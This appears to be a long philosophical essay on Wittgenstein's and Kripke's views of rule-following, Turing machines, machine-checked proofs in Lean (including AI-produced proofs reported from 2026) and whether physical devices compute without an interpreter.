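On 30 July 1947 Wittgenstein wrote down his remark that Turing's machines are humans who calculate. He added that one might also express what Turing says "in the form of games", especially games whose rules lead the player to a nonsensical instruction. His example is a version of the diagonal argument. Imagine a numbered list of rules for writing endless rows of digits:

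| Rule | Instruction | Row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write only 1s | 1 1 1 1 … |
| 2 | Write 0 and 1 in turn | 0 1 0 1 … |
| 3 | Write only 0s | 0 0 0 0 … |
| 4 | For each n, write the n-th digit that rule n gives | 1 1 0 ? |

A player following rule 4 takes the first digit from rule 1, the second from rule 2 and the third from rule 3. For the fourth, the player has to do whatever rule 4 requires. That instruction amounts to "Do the same as you are doing", which leaves the player with nothing to do.

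Turing's machine H gets stuck in the same way when it reaches its own description number. Wittgenstein's game doesn't prove Turing's theorem by itself, because one must also show that a machine for recognising circle-free machines would lead to such a list. But it presents the result as something that happens to a person following orders, which fits the human reading well.

Scholars disagree about whether the remark was friendly. Shanker's *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the nature of Church's thesis* (1987) treats the two men as opponents. In a later paper, Shanker holds that Turing counted a machine as calculating because its internal operations match those that guide a human computer. Shanker uses Wittgenstein to argue that this match is not enough, because a person who calculates can appeal to the rule to justify or correct a step, whereas the machine's parts merely move. On this reading,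 Turing described what people do and wrongly credited machines with it.

Juliet Floyd thinks Turing and Wittgenstein learned from each other. Floyd (2016), in *Chains of Life*, reports that Turing told his mother in February 1937 that he had sent Wittgenstein his paper, and that the two discussed it that summer. She suggests that Wittgenstein also influenced Turing, since Turing's machine tables resemble tables of instructions in Wittgenstein's earlier *Brown Book*. Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, reads some passages about machines in *Philosophical Investigations* as a warning against misusing Turing's idea. On her reading, people talk about an ideal machine as if all its future movements were already inside it, and then imagine that rules work like that too. Wittgenstein's biographer Ray Monk was not persuaded, and sees Wittgenstein as campaigning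 against Turing's whole way of thinking. Lupacchini, like Floyd, emphasises what the two shared, and thinks the remark captures the core of Turing's argument for his definition.

The friendly reading is the better account of the 1936 paper. Section 9 is about a person calculating, so calling the machines humans is no objection to the paper. Floyd's claims about influence are more speculative, because Turing could have arrived at tables of instructions without Wittgenstein's help. But Shanker is right that a disagreement remains, since the two men could agree about human clerks and still disagree about computers. Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates, and insisted that mathematical signs must also have a use "in mufti", meaning in civilian life outside mathematics. In the early 1930s he had said that the sentence "a machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", like asking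 what colour the number 3 is. Turing designed a test for the question of whether machines think in 1950.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* contains the best-known argument for the agreement view. Kripke said he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, so readers can assess it without deciding whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

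Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5 if she still means by "+" what she meant before, because what she meant before was "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

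So 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as in addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum the woman has done fits both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and admits that the suggestion about quus is wild. But if the suggestion is false, some fact about the woman must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

She might say she learned a method: count out one heap of marbles, count out another, put them together and count the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the two original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Each explanation uses words the sceptic can also question.

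The sceptic's doubt also applies to machine tables. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, points out that the sceptic can ask whether "scan symbol" means scan or "squan", where squanning is like scanning except that it gives the answer 5 when the symbol is "57". Turing broke calculation into the smallest possible steps, but somebody still has to understand the instructions for those steps.

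Kripke rejects many other candidates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists. They include the answers she is disposed to give, some special experience she has while adding, and an image in her mind. A mental picture of two heaps, for example, doesn't determine how she should use it when the heaps are large.

Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for such a fact and ask instead when people may say that the woman means plus. He replies that they may if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If she begins to answer 5, they will correct her, and if correction never works, they will stop treating her as someone who adds. Kripke concludes that nobody can follow a rule when considered entirely apart from a community.

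### Why a machine does not settle the matter

The woman could build an adding machine and say that by "+" she means whatever function it computes. Kripke argued against this in the book and in a 1984 lecture on functionalism. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) describes the lecture. Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role. On one version, mental states are like the states of a running program.

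Kripke's argument begins with the fact that every real machine is finite. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below some enormous N and gives 0 otherwise. If N has more digits than there are particles in the visible universe, no machine will ever have room to write out an input that large, so a calculator's actual results fit both functions.

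Machines also break down. If the function a machine computes were simply whatever it does, a faulty calculator would perfectly compute a strange function that includes all its faults. Defining the function as the one the machine would compute if nothing went wrong requires knowing what the machine is supposed to do, since otherwise one can't tell whether something has gone wrong. A calculator that shows 5 for 68 + 57 might be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, stresses that one can't use faults to find out which program a machine is running, because the program determines what counts as a fault.

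People rarely notice this difficulty because they can ask what a calculator's designers intended. Kripke imagines a machine that "just fell from the sky". Physicists could describe how its parts move, but on his view their description would not show how the parts ought to move. No human designed the brain, so if Kripke is right, the physical facts about a brain don't determine which program it runs. This conclusion would be a serious problem for computationalism, and it is close to John Searle's claim that computation exists only relative to an observer.

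Evolution might supply a standard for the brain. Hearts that pumped blood helped our ancestors survive, so we can call a heart faulty when it fails to pump blood. Ruth Millikan gives a similar account of meaning. Burgess objects that natural selection has no intentions and so gives the heart no purpose. That seems hasty, because a history of selection is a fact, and doctors can tell a diseased heart from a healthy one without believing in a designer. But Kripke's example is a problem for the appeal to evolution. Nobody's ancestors survived because they meant multiplication rather than nultiplication, since the two never differ in any case that could have affected them.

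### Building a machine by hand

Kripke treats the designer's intentions as given. In *Thinking Like a Machine* (2023), Dipanjan Saha, Phillip Brooker, Michael Mair and Stuart Reeves examine what designers do. They work in ethnomethodology, the study of the practical methods people use to organise their everyday activities. They treated Turing's 1936 paper as a set of building instructions and made, on paper, a Turing machine that tests whether a number is divisible by three.

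They had to make many choices that Turing's paper does not settle. They decided that the machine should write the remainder after division by three, so that a 0 means "divisible". They wrote numbers in binary, which needs fewer rules than decimal notation, and let the machine move only to the right. Then they worked through 0, 1 and 2, adding rules as each new situation came up, until they noticed that three states were enough. Their finished table comes to this, with the machine moving right after each digit:

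| State | On 0, go to | On 1, go to | On a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (remainder 0) | A | B | write 0 and halt |
| B (remainder 1) | C | A | write 1 and halt |
| C (remainder 2) | B | C | write 2 and halt |

In a test on 1001, which is nine in binary, the machine starts in state A, passes through B, C and B, returns to A and writes 0.

Once the table is complete, the machine appears to work on its own, and nothing in the table records how people chose the problem, the notation and the rules. Saha and colleagues call this a "disappearing act" and think it also happens with modern AI. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind that some writers have described as largely independent of human knowledge. They argue that such descriptions leave out the researchers who developed it from the earlier AlphaGo, and they conclude that "AIs cannot produce themselves".

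Someone who found the machine table in this exercise without any explanation could follow it perfectly and never learn that it has anything to do with division. The final 0 means "divisible by three" because of how people use the machine.

It doesn't follow that people's agreement makes the table correct. The authors say that their worked examples prove it correct for every number. No finite set of tests can prove that, but a short argument can. Writing another binary digit at the end of a number doubles the number and adds the digit, so the new remainder depends only on the old remainder and the new digit. In state B the old remainder is 1, and a further 1 gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which leaves remainder 0, so the machine should go to A. The other five cases also come out right. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having built the machine.

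The exercise also doesn't show that people have to write the rules. The table has six places for a next state and three states to choose from, so there are 3^6 = 729 possible tables. Only one gives the right remainders for 0 to 5, and a simple program could find it by trying them all. Saha and colleagues could fairly reply that somebody had to choose the test and write the search program. But the more of the work a program does, the less this reply bears on what the program itself has achieved. A teacher chooses and marks a pupil's exercises, but the pupil still does the sums. The study usefully corrects talk of machines that made themselves, but it gives no reason to deny that a machine calculates, or that it thinks.

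### Agreement in opinion and agreement in practice

Wittgenstein said in his 1939 lectures that the truths of logic rest on "a consensus of action", meaning that people count and react in the same way, and not on shared opinions. On this view, correctness depends on agreement, but people could not make 68 + 57 equal 5 by voting for it.

Suppose ten people work out 47 + 38. Nine get 75 and one gets 85. The nine are wrong because they forgot to carry the 1, and they will normally admit it when the tenth person shows them. The tenth person can show them this only because all ten already read the digits alike, accept that 7 and 8 make 15, and regard a forgotten carry as a mistake. They did not reach this agreement by voting, and they had it before they formed an opinion about the sum.

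Wittgenstein also imagined two people without this common ground. One accepts a calculation, the other rejects it, and they cannot reach an understanding however often they go over it together. He denied that both would be calculating and merely getting different results. He thought calculation requires an "agreement of ratifications", and without it they would be doing something else. Measurement similarly depends on agreement, because people would have no practice of measuring if nobody ever got the same length twice. Surveyors still do not decide how tall a mountain is.

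This is a good reply to the objection that the view makes truth a matter of vote. If everyone started answering "5" to "68 + 57" tomorrow, the sum of 68 and 57 would still be 125. Either people would have begun to use "+" to mean quus, or they would all be making a mistake.

The agreement view has difficulty with a mistake that nobody could ever discover. Suppose some quirk of the human brain makes everyone go wrong at the same point in very long sums, and every time they check, they repeat the error. A defender of the view can reply that the error would probably show up when people subtracted, counted, or added the numbers in a different order. But suppose those checks miss it too. If correctness consists only in the practice of checking, the wrong answer is then correct. That conclusion, which most mathematicians would reject, is a good reason to doubt the strongest version of the agreement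 view.

### Dispositions and objective rules

Opponents of the agreement view need something other than agreement to make 125 the right answer to the woman's question. One suggestion is that she means plus because she is disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who often forgets to carry still means addition, even though he is disposed to give wrong sums. Finally, Kripke thinks a disposition concerns what someone will say, while meaning concerns what they should say. Many philosophers dispute this last objection. They accept that answers can be correct or incorrect, but deny that meaning by itself creates any obligation.

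Turing's analysis helps answer the objection about long numbers. To add numbers of any length, the woman needs only dispositions that match the 200 or so rules for adding a column, and a way to move to the next column. The machine for dividing by three works similarly. If we know a device has three states and reads one digit at a time, its answers for 0 to 5 determine its answers for every number. A device that gave correct remainders up to 56 and 0 for every number after that would need more states, and an engineer could look for them.

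Facts about how a device works can rule out quus as Kripke first defined it. The sceptic can still move the exception to a point the device will never reach, such as its 10^100th step. The natural reply is that the parts would go on behaving in the same way if they lasted, but the sceptic will ask what "the same way" means. That doubt applies equally to every prediction in physics, which makes scepticism harder to accept but does not refute it. Real parts also wear out and develop faults, so one still has to say which of a device's dispositions belong to its proper working.

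Philosophers who try to answer Kripke's sceptic usually explain the meaning of only a few kinds of word. Sprevak argues that if the rules for using language are computable, an answer for a small basic vocabulary extends to all other words, through algorithms that use only the basic ones. Someone who could explain what makes "scan", "write" and "move" mean what they do would then have an answer about "plus" as well. This would make the task much smaller, but nobody has an explanation that most philosophers accept.

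Another suggestion is that the rule of addition exists independently of people and fixes every sum in advance. Kripke's sceptic can accept this, because quaddition also fixes all its results in advance. The question is what connects the woman's "+" to addition rather than quaddition. Saying that she grasps addition names the connection without explaining it. Perhaps it has no explanation, and it is a basic fact about her that she means addition. Kripke finds it mysterious that a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many cases, which is a reason to want an explanation but does not prove that there is no such state.

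The agreement view has a similar problem, because all the people who have ever lived have done only finitely many sums, and infinitely many functions fit those sums. If one woman's past doesn't determine that she meant plus, it is hard to see how adding everyone else's past could help. Kripke's solution avoids this objection only because he describes when people may say that someone means plus, and doesn't claim that agreement is the fact that makes it true. Agreement is therefore a better explanation of how people teach arithmetic and catch mistakes than of why 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57.

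### Whether a machine could take part

On Kripke's account, whether people may say that someone adds depends on that person's answers and how others respond to them. The account doesn't mention what an adder is made of. A pocket calculator gives the answers we accept more reliably than any person does. But when it goes wrong, its owner repairs it or throws it away, and nobody explains the mistake to it. It can reveal its owner's mistakes only by displaying a different number.

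Turing also thought about less isolated machines. In 1948, in a passage that Lupacchini quotes, he described a person as a machine subject to much "interference", because people constantly communicate with others and receive impressions from their surroundings. Someone who concentrates and shuts this out comes close to a machine without interference. The clerk of 1936 is such a person. Turing wanted to build machines that could learn from experience, and such a machine, like a child, has to be capable of making mistakes. In 1947, he had asked whether people must always treat machines as slaves that only carry out instructions.

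A critic like Shanker could object that a machine which changes its answer after a correction has only adjusted itself, as a thermostat does, and has not recognised a mistake. Teachers who suspect that a pupil is only repeating what they have just heard ask the pupil to find an error without help, try an unfamiliar problem, explain a step, or correct somebody else's work. Conversational AI programs can already do all of these things to some extent, though not always reliably. Machines also seem able to meet the demand for a use "in mufti", since a robot that counts the boxes in a warehouse and orders more when they run low uses numbers outside mathematics.

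The agreement view therefore gives no reason in principle to exclude machines from the practice. A philosopher who wants to exclude them has to argue that following a rule requires something else, such as consciousness or a living body. But the view implies that a machine needs more than the right machine table to calculate in the full human sense. A machine that met the further conditions would calculate as people do, and this alone would not show whether it had experiences or could think about anything besides sums.

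## Whether machine-checked proofs still depend on human judgement

A proof that no person has checked is a good test of the claim that correct calculation depends on a shared human practice of checking. Church had a human in mind when he described a listener demanding to be convinced. Lean and similar programs can now check proofs in that listener's place, and in 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of several famous theorems that are far too long for anyone to check by hand.

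### Proof as a social process

The classic argument that people are indispensable comes from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). Their paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describes a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and sends a polished version to a journal. Readers who believe it put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. The community treats the theorem as established only after much of this has happened.

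Mathematicians sometimes correct each other's proofs. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but nobody could find an error in either. Then a third group reached the American result by another route, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider its proof.

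De Millo and colleagues were criticising program verification, which means proving that a program does what its specification requires. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They argued that nobody would read, discuss or reuse the proof, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all. They added that the message would never appear anyway, because every large program contains faults.

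Leslie Lamport answered De Millo and colleagues' paper in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. He later said it made excellent observations but thought it had compared sensible engineering with only the most naive kind of verification. The paper was certainly too pessimistic about formal proof in mathematics. De Millo and colleagues expected that almost no theorem would ever get a full formal proof, but Lean's shared library, Mathlib, now has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. That is still less than two years' output at the rate the paper quoted, 200,000 new theorems a year.

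Another of their objections has held up much better. People start with an informal idea of what a program should do, and somebody has to turn that idea into a formal specification. No formal proof can show that this was done correctly.

### A proof too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved Kempe's theorem, that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any map. They analysed about 10,000 cases by hand and about a billion more by computer. Lipton (2009), in *The Four Color Theorem*, describes the result as a proof that no human can check.

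Some mathematicians complained that the proof didn't explain why the theorem was true. Others worried that the program might contain a mistake, or that its calculations might not establish the theorem. A formal proof can address these doubts about correctness, but not the complaint about explanation.

Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, using the proof checker Coq. It includes the calculations and the reasons why they prove the theorem. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier writes that people need to review only the statement of the theorem, because Coq checks the other 99.8% of the text. Readers now have to trust Coq instead of the program Appel and Haken used in their earlier proof.

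### How a proof checker works

Someone using Lean can write a proof in large steps, such as an instruction to simplify an equation. One part of Lean expands these into a proof that omits nothing. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, then checks every step of this proof against fixed rules. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that a proof counts only once it has passed the kernel.

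A kernel for the stroke system would need only a few lines of code. Suppose a search program proposes deriving II + II = IIIII from II + I = III by rule 2. The kernel adds one stroke before the equals sign and one at the end, gets II + II = IIII, compares this with the proposed line and rejects it. Neither the search program's size nor how it found the proposal affects this check.

People can therefore let an unreliable program write proofs if the kernel is reliable. This has become important because AI has made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

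### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so there is a short and perfectly valid disproof:

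1. Let a = b = c = 0 and n = 3.
2. Then a^n + b^n = 0 + 0 = 0, and c^n = 0.
3. So a^n + b^n = c^n, and the statement is false.

If someone misstates Fermat's Last Theorem in a proof assistant and then validly disproves the misstated version, the kernel should accept the proof. It would still be wrong to announce that a computer had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof is about a different statement.

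This mistake would at least stop people from proving the theorem, but a mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to formalise Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and carelessly defines a prime as a number with no divisor larger than itself. Every positive whole number meets this definition. Any even number n is then the sum of the "primes" 1 and n − 1, and the conjecture has a one-line proof.

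Real cases are usually less silly, but detecting them can take a lot of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

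Sometimes even the statement of a theorem is too long to take in. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, because a random slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it would not reveal a slip that made the theorem easier to prove.

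### Which axioms the proof uses

A proof can also reach the right statement from assumptions that nobody should accept. The security company Trail of Bits found such a case, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a function for cutting a piece out of a text. By the function's logical definition, a cut far beyond the end of the text gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Using both versions, one could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and this contradiction implies every statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

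The kernel had worked correctly, but the proof used an extra axiom, which in effect assumes that whatever the compiled code outputs is true. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem showed this one alongside Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who ran the command and understood the list would have known not to rely on the proof.

Which axioms to accept is a matter of judgement. One of the three axioms on the standard list is a version of the axiom of choice, which some mathematicians reject because it asserts that certain objects exist without giving any way to construct them.

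### Whether the kernel is sound

In July 2026 Lean's kernel itself failed by accepting an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, written in Lean with AI assistance, on 25 July. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it.

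Lean's creator, de Moura, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, so someone could hide an illegitimate expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug caused it to accept this expression. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of an outright contradiction, and Lean's developers prepared a fix within an hour of the report.

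If two checkers each miss one bad proof in a thousand, the chance that both miss the same one is one in a million only when their failures are unrelated and nobody is looking for those failures. The Collatz proof exploited both faults at once. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson sharply questioned the value of independent checking. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared keeping complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere. De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens this argument by reporting that an AI system specialised in security had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

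Lean's developers have also tried to prove that a checker is reliable. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which is somewhat circular, but a mistake in the old kernel would matter only if it happened to hide a fault in the new one. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof does not cover faults in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against those, the developers made a second version in another programming language.

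Even a perfect kernel has to run on a physical machine. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used this fact to attack program verification in general. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program is only a causal model of that structure, so no proof can guarantee how it will perform.

Fetzer's article provoked some furious replies. One letter, printed as *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting verification as an attempt to provide absolute guarantees. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that Turing had proved a small program correct in the 1940s.

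Fetzer was right that a proof about a program can't rule out a faulty chip. But a mathematician's brain is a physical object too, and it makes far more errors per step than a chip does. Repeating the check on several different machines guards against physical failure better than having people do it.

### Three proofs from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, found by its AI agents, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. AI also produced a Lean version of the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two do not correspond. An AI system may change the argument to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so the Lean proof may be valid even if the written one contains an error.

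If the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem, the machine-checked proof establishes it even if the written argument is flawed. But anyone who wants to know why the equations break down will read the written argument, which the kernel has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, even harder than determining whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts. That rules out a method that always works, but people or AI systems may still translate a particular paper correctly, just as they can often tell that a particular machine halts.

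The second case is VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but again only the signs differ. There is a fast way to calculate determinants, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for permanents using only addition and multiplication. (In number systems where plus and minus come to the same thing, the two are equal, and the conjecture needs a different example.)

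An internal Claude model proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the model found the argument, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while researchers at Anthropic helped to improve the presentation. When Anthropic released the proof, it said that no human mathematician had checked it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that OpenAI published its own proof, with 440,000 lines of Lean, less than four hours later.

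Lean had checked every step, so people did not need to look for a gap in the reasoning. They still had to confirm that the Lean theorem was the one in the paper, with no condition missing or definition altered. The second proof gives some reassurance, much as the third group's result did in the topology dispute, because the same misstatement is less likely to appear in two systems than in one.

People had the least left to confirm in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note. Reading the code at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 97 years.

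A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched this definition exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

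Two days after the release, the German news site KIberblick noted in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody yet understood the proof. De Millo and colleagues would have found that unacceptable. They quoted the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof makes us wiser, and by that standard the Riemann proof was not yet a good one. But they were wrong that people can only believe an unread proof blindly, because those who certified this one had specific reasons for confidence, each of which a sceptic could test.

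The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't count himself as knowing a result until he has studied it. By that strict standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use, since no one has time to work through them all. Relying on Lean also differs from relying on a famous professor, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

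### What is left for people, and for the agreement view

People are no longer needed to compare each line of a proof with the next, the work Church gave to the listener. They are still needed to decide whether a formal statement has the intended meaning, though perhaps not because they are better at it. An AI system might well read 5,600 lines of definitions more carefully than a tired mathematician. But whether a piece of code states the Riemann hypothesis depends on what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis", so any reviewer, human or not, has to go by their usage.

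There is still a social process. People vetted the definition, supervised Claude while it wrote con-leche, fixed bugs in the kernel, and compared results on a public forum. But they did this without following the proof, which is very different from what De Millo and colleagues described. Their paper was mainly about how mathematicians become confident in a theorem. The agreement view is a stronger claim, about what it means for a step to be correct.

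Suppose machine-checked proofs depend on human judgement in the sense that a step is correct because people have checked and accepted it. Then nearly all the steps of the Riemann proof would be neither correct nor incorrect, because nobody has checked more than a tiny part of it. One could answer that people accept the steps indirectly, by accepting whatever the standard checkers accept. But then the Collatz disproof would have been valid until Lean's developers fixed the kernel, and it makes far more sense to say that it was never valid.

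Someone who thinks people's actual checking makes proofs valid could instead say that a correct step is one people *would* accept if they checked carefully enough. This fits the Collatz case, because people did find the error. But it also means a proof can be valid without anyone having checked it, which contradicts the original view.

The other form of the view concerns what makes a rule require one step and not another, and machine checking makes it neither stronger nor weaker. De Moura called the kernel's failure an implementation bug, meaning that the program did not do what Lean's logic requires. If the rules of that logic were whatever the kernel does, the kernel could not have had a bug. Its developers had to compare it with the rules as they understood them, which is Kripke's point about faulty calculators. The proof about con-leche compares a program with a written definition, and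 Kripke's sceptic can ask what fixes the meaning of that definition. The sceptic could ask the same about the instruction "add one stroke" when a child follows it with a pencil.

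## Whether a physical device computes without someone to interpret it

A proof checker like Lean's kernel checks nothing until a physical machine runs it. The machine contains changing voltages rather than axioms or formulas, yet engineers can say with confidence which program it is running. The relation between a physical object and the abstract computation it carries out is called *implementation*. The mathematics of Turing machines doesn't explain this relation, because a machine table lists states and symbols, not the voltages, gears or nerve cells that might implement them.

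What does a calculator have that a rock lacks? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes that being modeled by a program isn't enough, since programs also model rivers and hurricanes, and few people think that rivers calculate. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early answer in the 1960s, now known as the *simple mapping account*. It requires only that an object's physical states can be paired with the states of a computation so that the object's changes match the computation's steps.

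But people choose the pairing, so perhaps they also decide what the object computes. Some philosophers conclude that an object computes only relative to an interpreter, and that computing therefore can't give anything a mind.

### One circuit, two gates

Suppose a circuit has two inputs and one output, and the output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. What it computes seems to depend on what "high" means:

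| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If 1 stands for "true", the third column is the truth table for "and", and engineers would call the circuit an AND gate. The fourth column is the truth table for "or", which makes the same circuit an OR gate. Schweizer gives a similar example in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* and adds that the table for "and" also gives the product of two numbers when each is 0 or 1, so the circuit could be a small multiplier.

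The AND and OR descriptions of the circuit differ less than they seem to. Exchanging 0 and 1 turns the AND table into the OR table, and in both tables one pair of inputs gives a different output from the other three. People supply the labels, but the circuit has this pattern whichever labels they use.

Shagrir (2022) gives a harder case in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, using gates whose voltages can be low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10). The first gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The second gate's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Both gates receive the same two inputs.

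If low and medium voltages both mean 0 and high means 1, this pair of gates adds two binary digits. The first gate gives the carry and the second gives the last digit. With two high inputs, the outputs are high and medium, which reads as 10, binary for two. But if medium and high both mean 1, the same outputs read as 11, and the device is two OR gates side by side. Swapping 0 and 1 cannot turn one description into the other. The interpreter therefore chooses which pattern to describe by choosing how to group the voltages, but both patterns are present in them.

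### Searle's wall

John Searle gave interpretation a much larger role in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 lecture that compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor must have a particular physical effect, so it can't be made of pigeons. But a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, and another philosopher had suggested that trained pigeons could serve as one. Searle concluded that, on the textbook definition, everything is a digital computer under some description. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in it matched the program's structure. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program in the brain.

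Searle repeated the claim in a 1992 book but never proved it. Shagrir reports that Copeland proved it in 1996. The proof shows that some labelling of the wall will always fit, if the wall has enough distinguishable parts and the same memory location can be assigned to a different part at each moment. Copeland didn't accept Searle's conclusion, and took the proof as a reason to be stricter about labels.

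Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". By this he means that being a symbol, unlike having a certain mass, is not a physical property. A rock shaped exactly like a chair would not function as a chair until someone used it as one. Searle accepts that a brain might contain a pattern of events that matches a program, but he denies that the brain would be computing unless someone interpreted the pattern as a computation.

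The philosopher John Preston separates this objection from the example of the wall, and reads it as an argument that computing can never be enough for meaning. Applied to minds in general, the argument is:

1. An object computes only relative to someone who interprets it or uses it as a computer.
2. A thing that has a mind has it whether or not anyone interprets it that way.
3. If carrying out the right computations were enough to give an object a mind, the object would have that mind only relative to an interpreter.
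4. So carrying out the right computations is not enough to give an object a mind.

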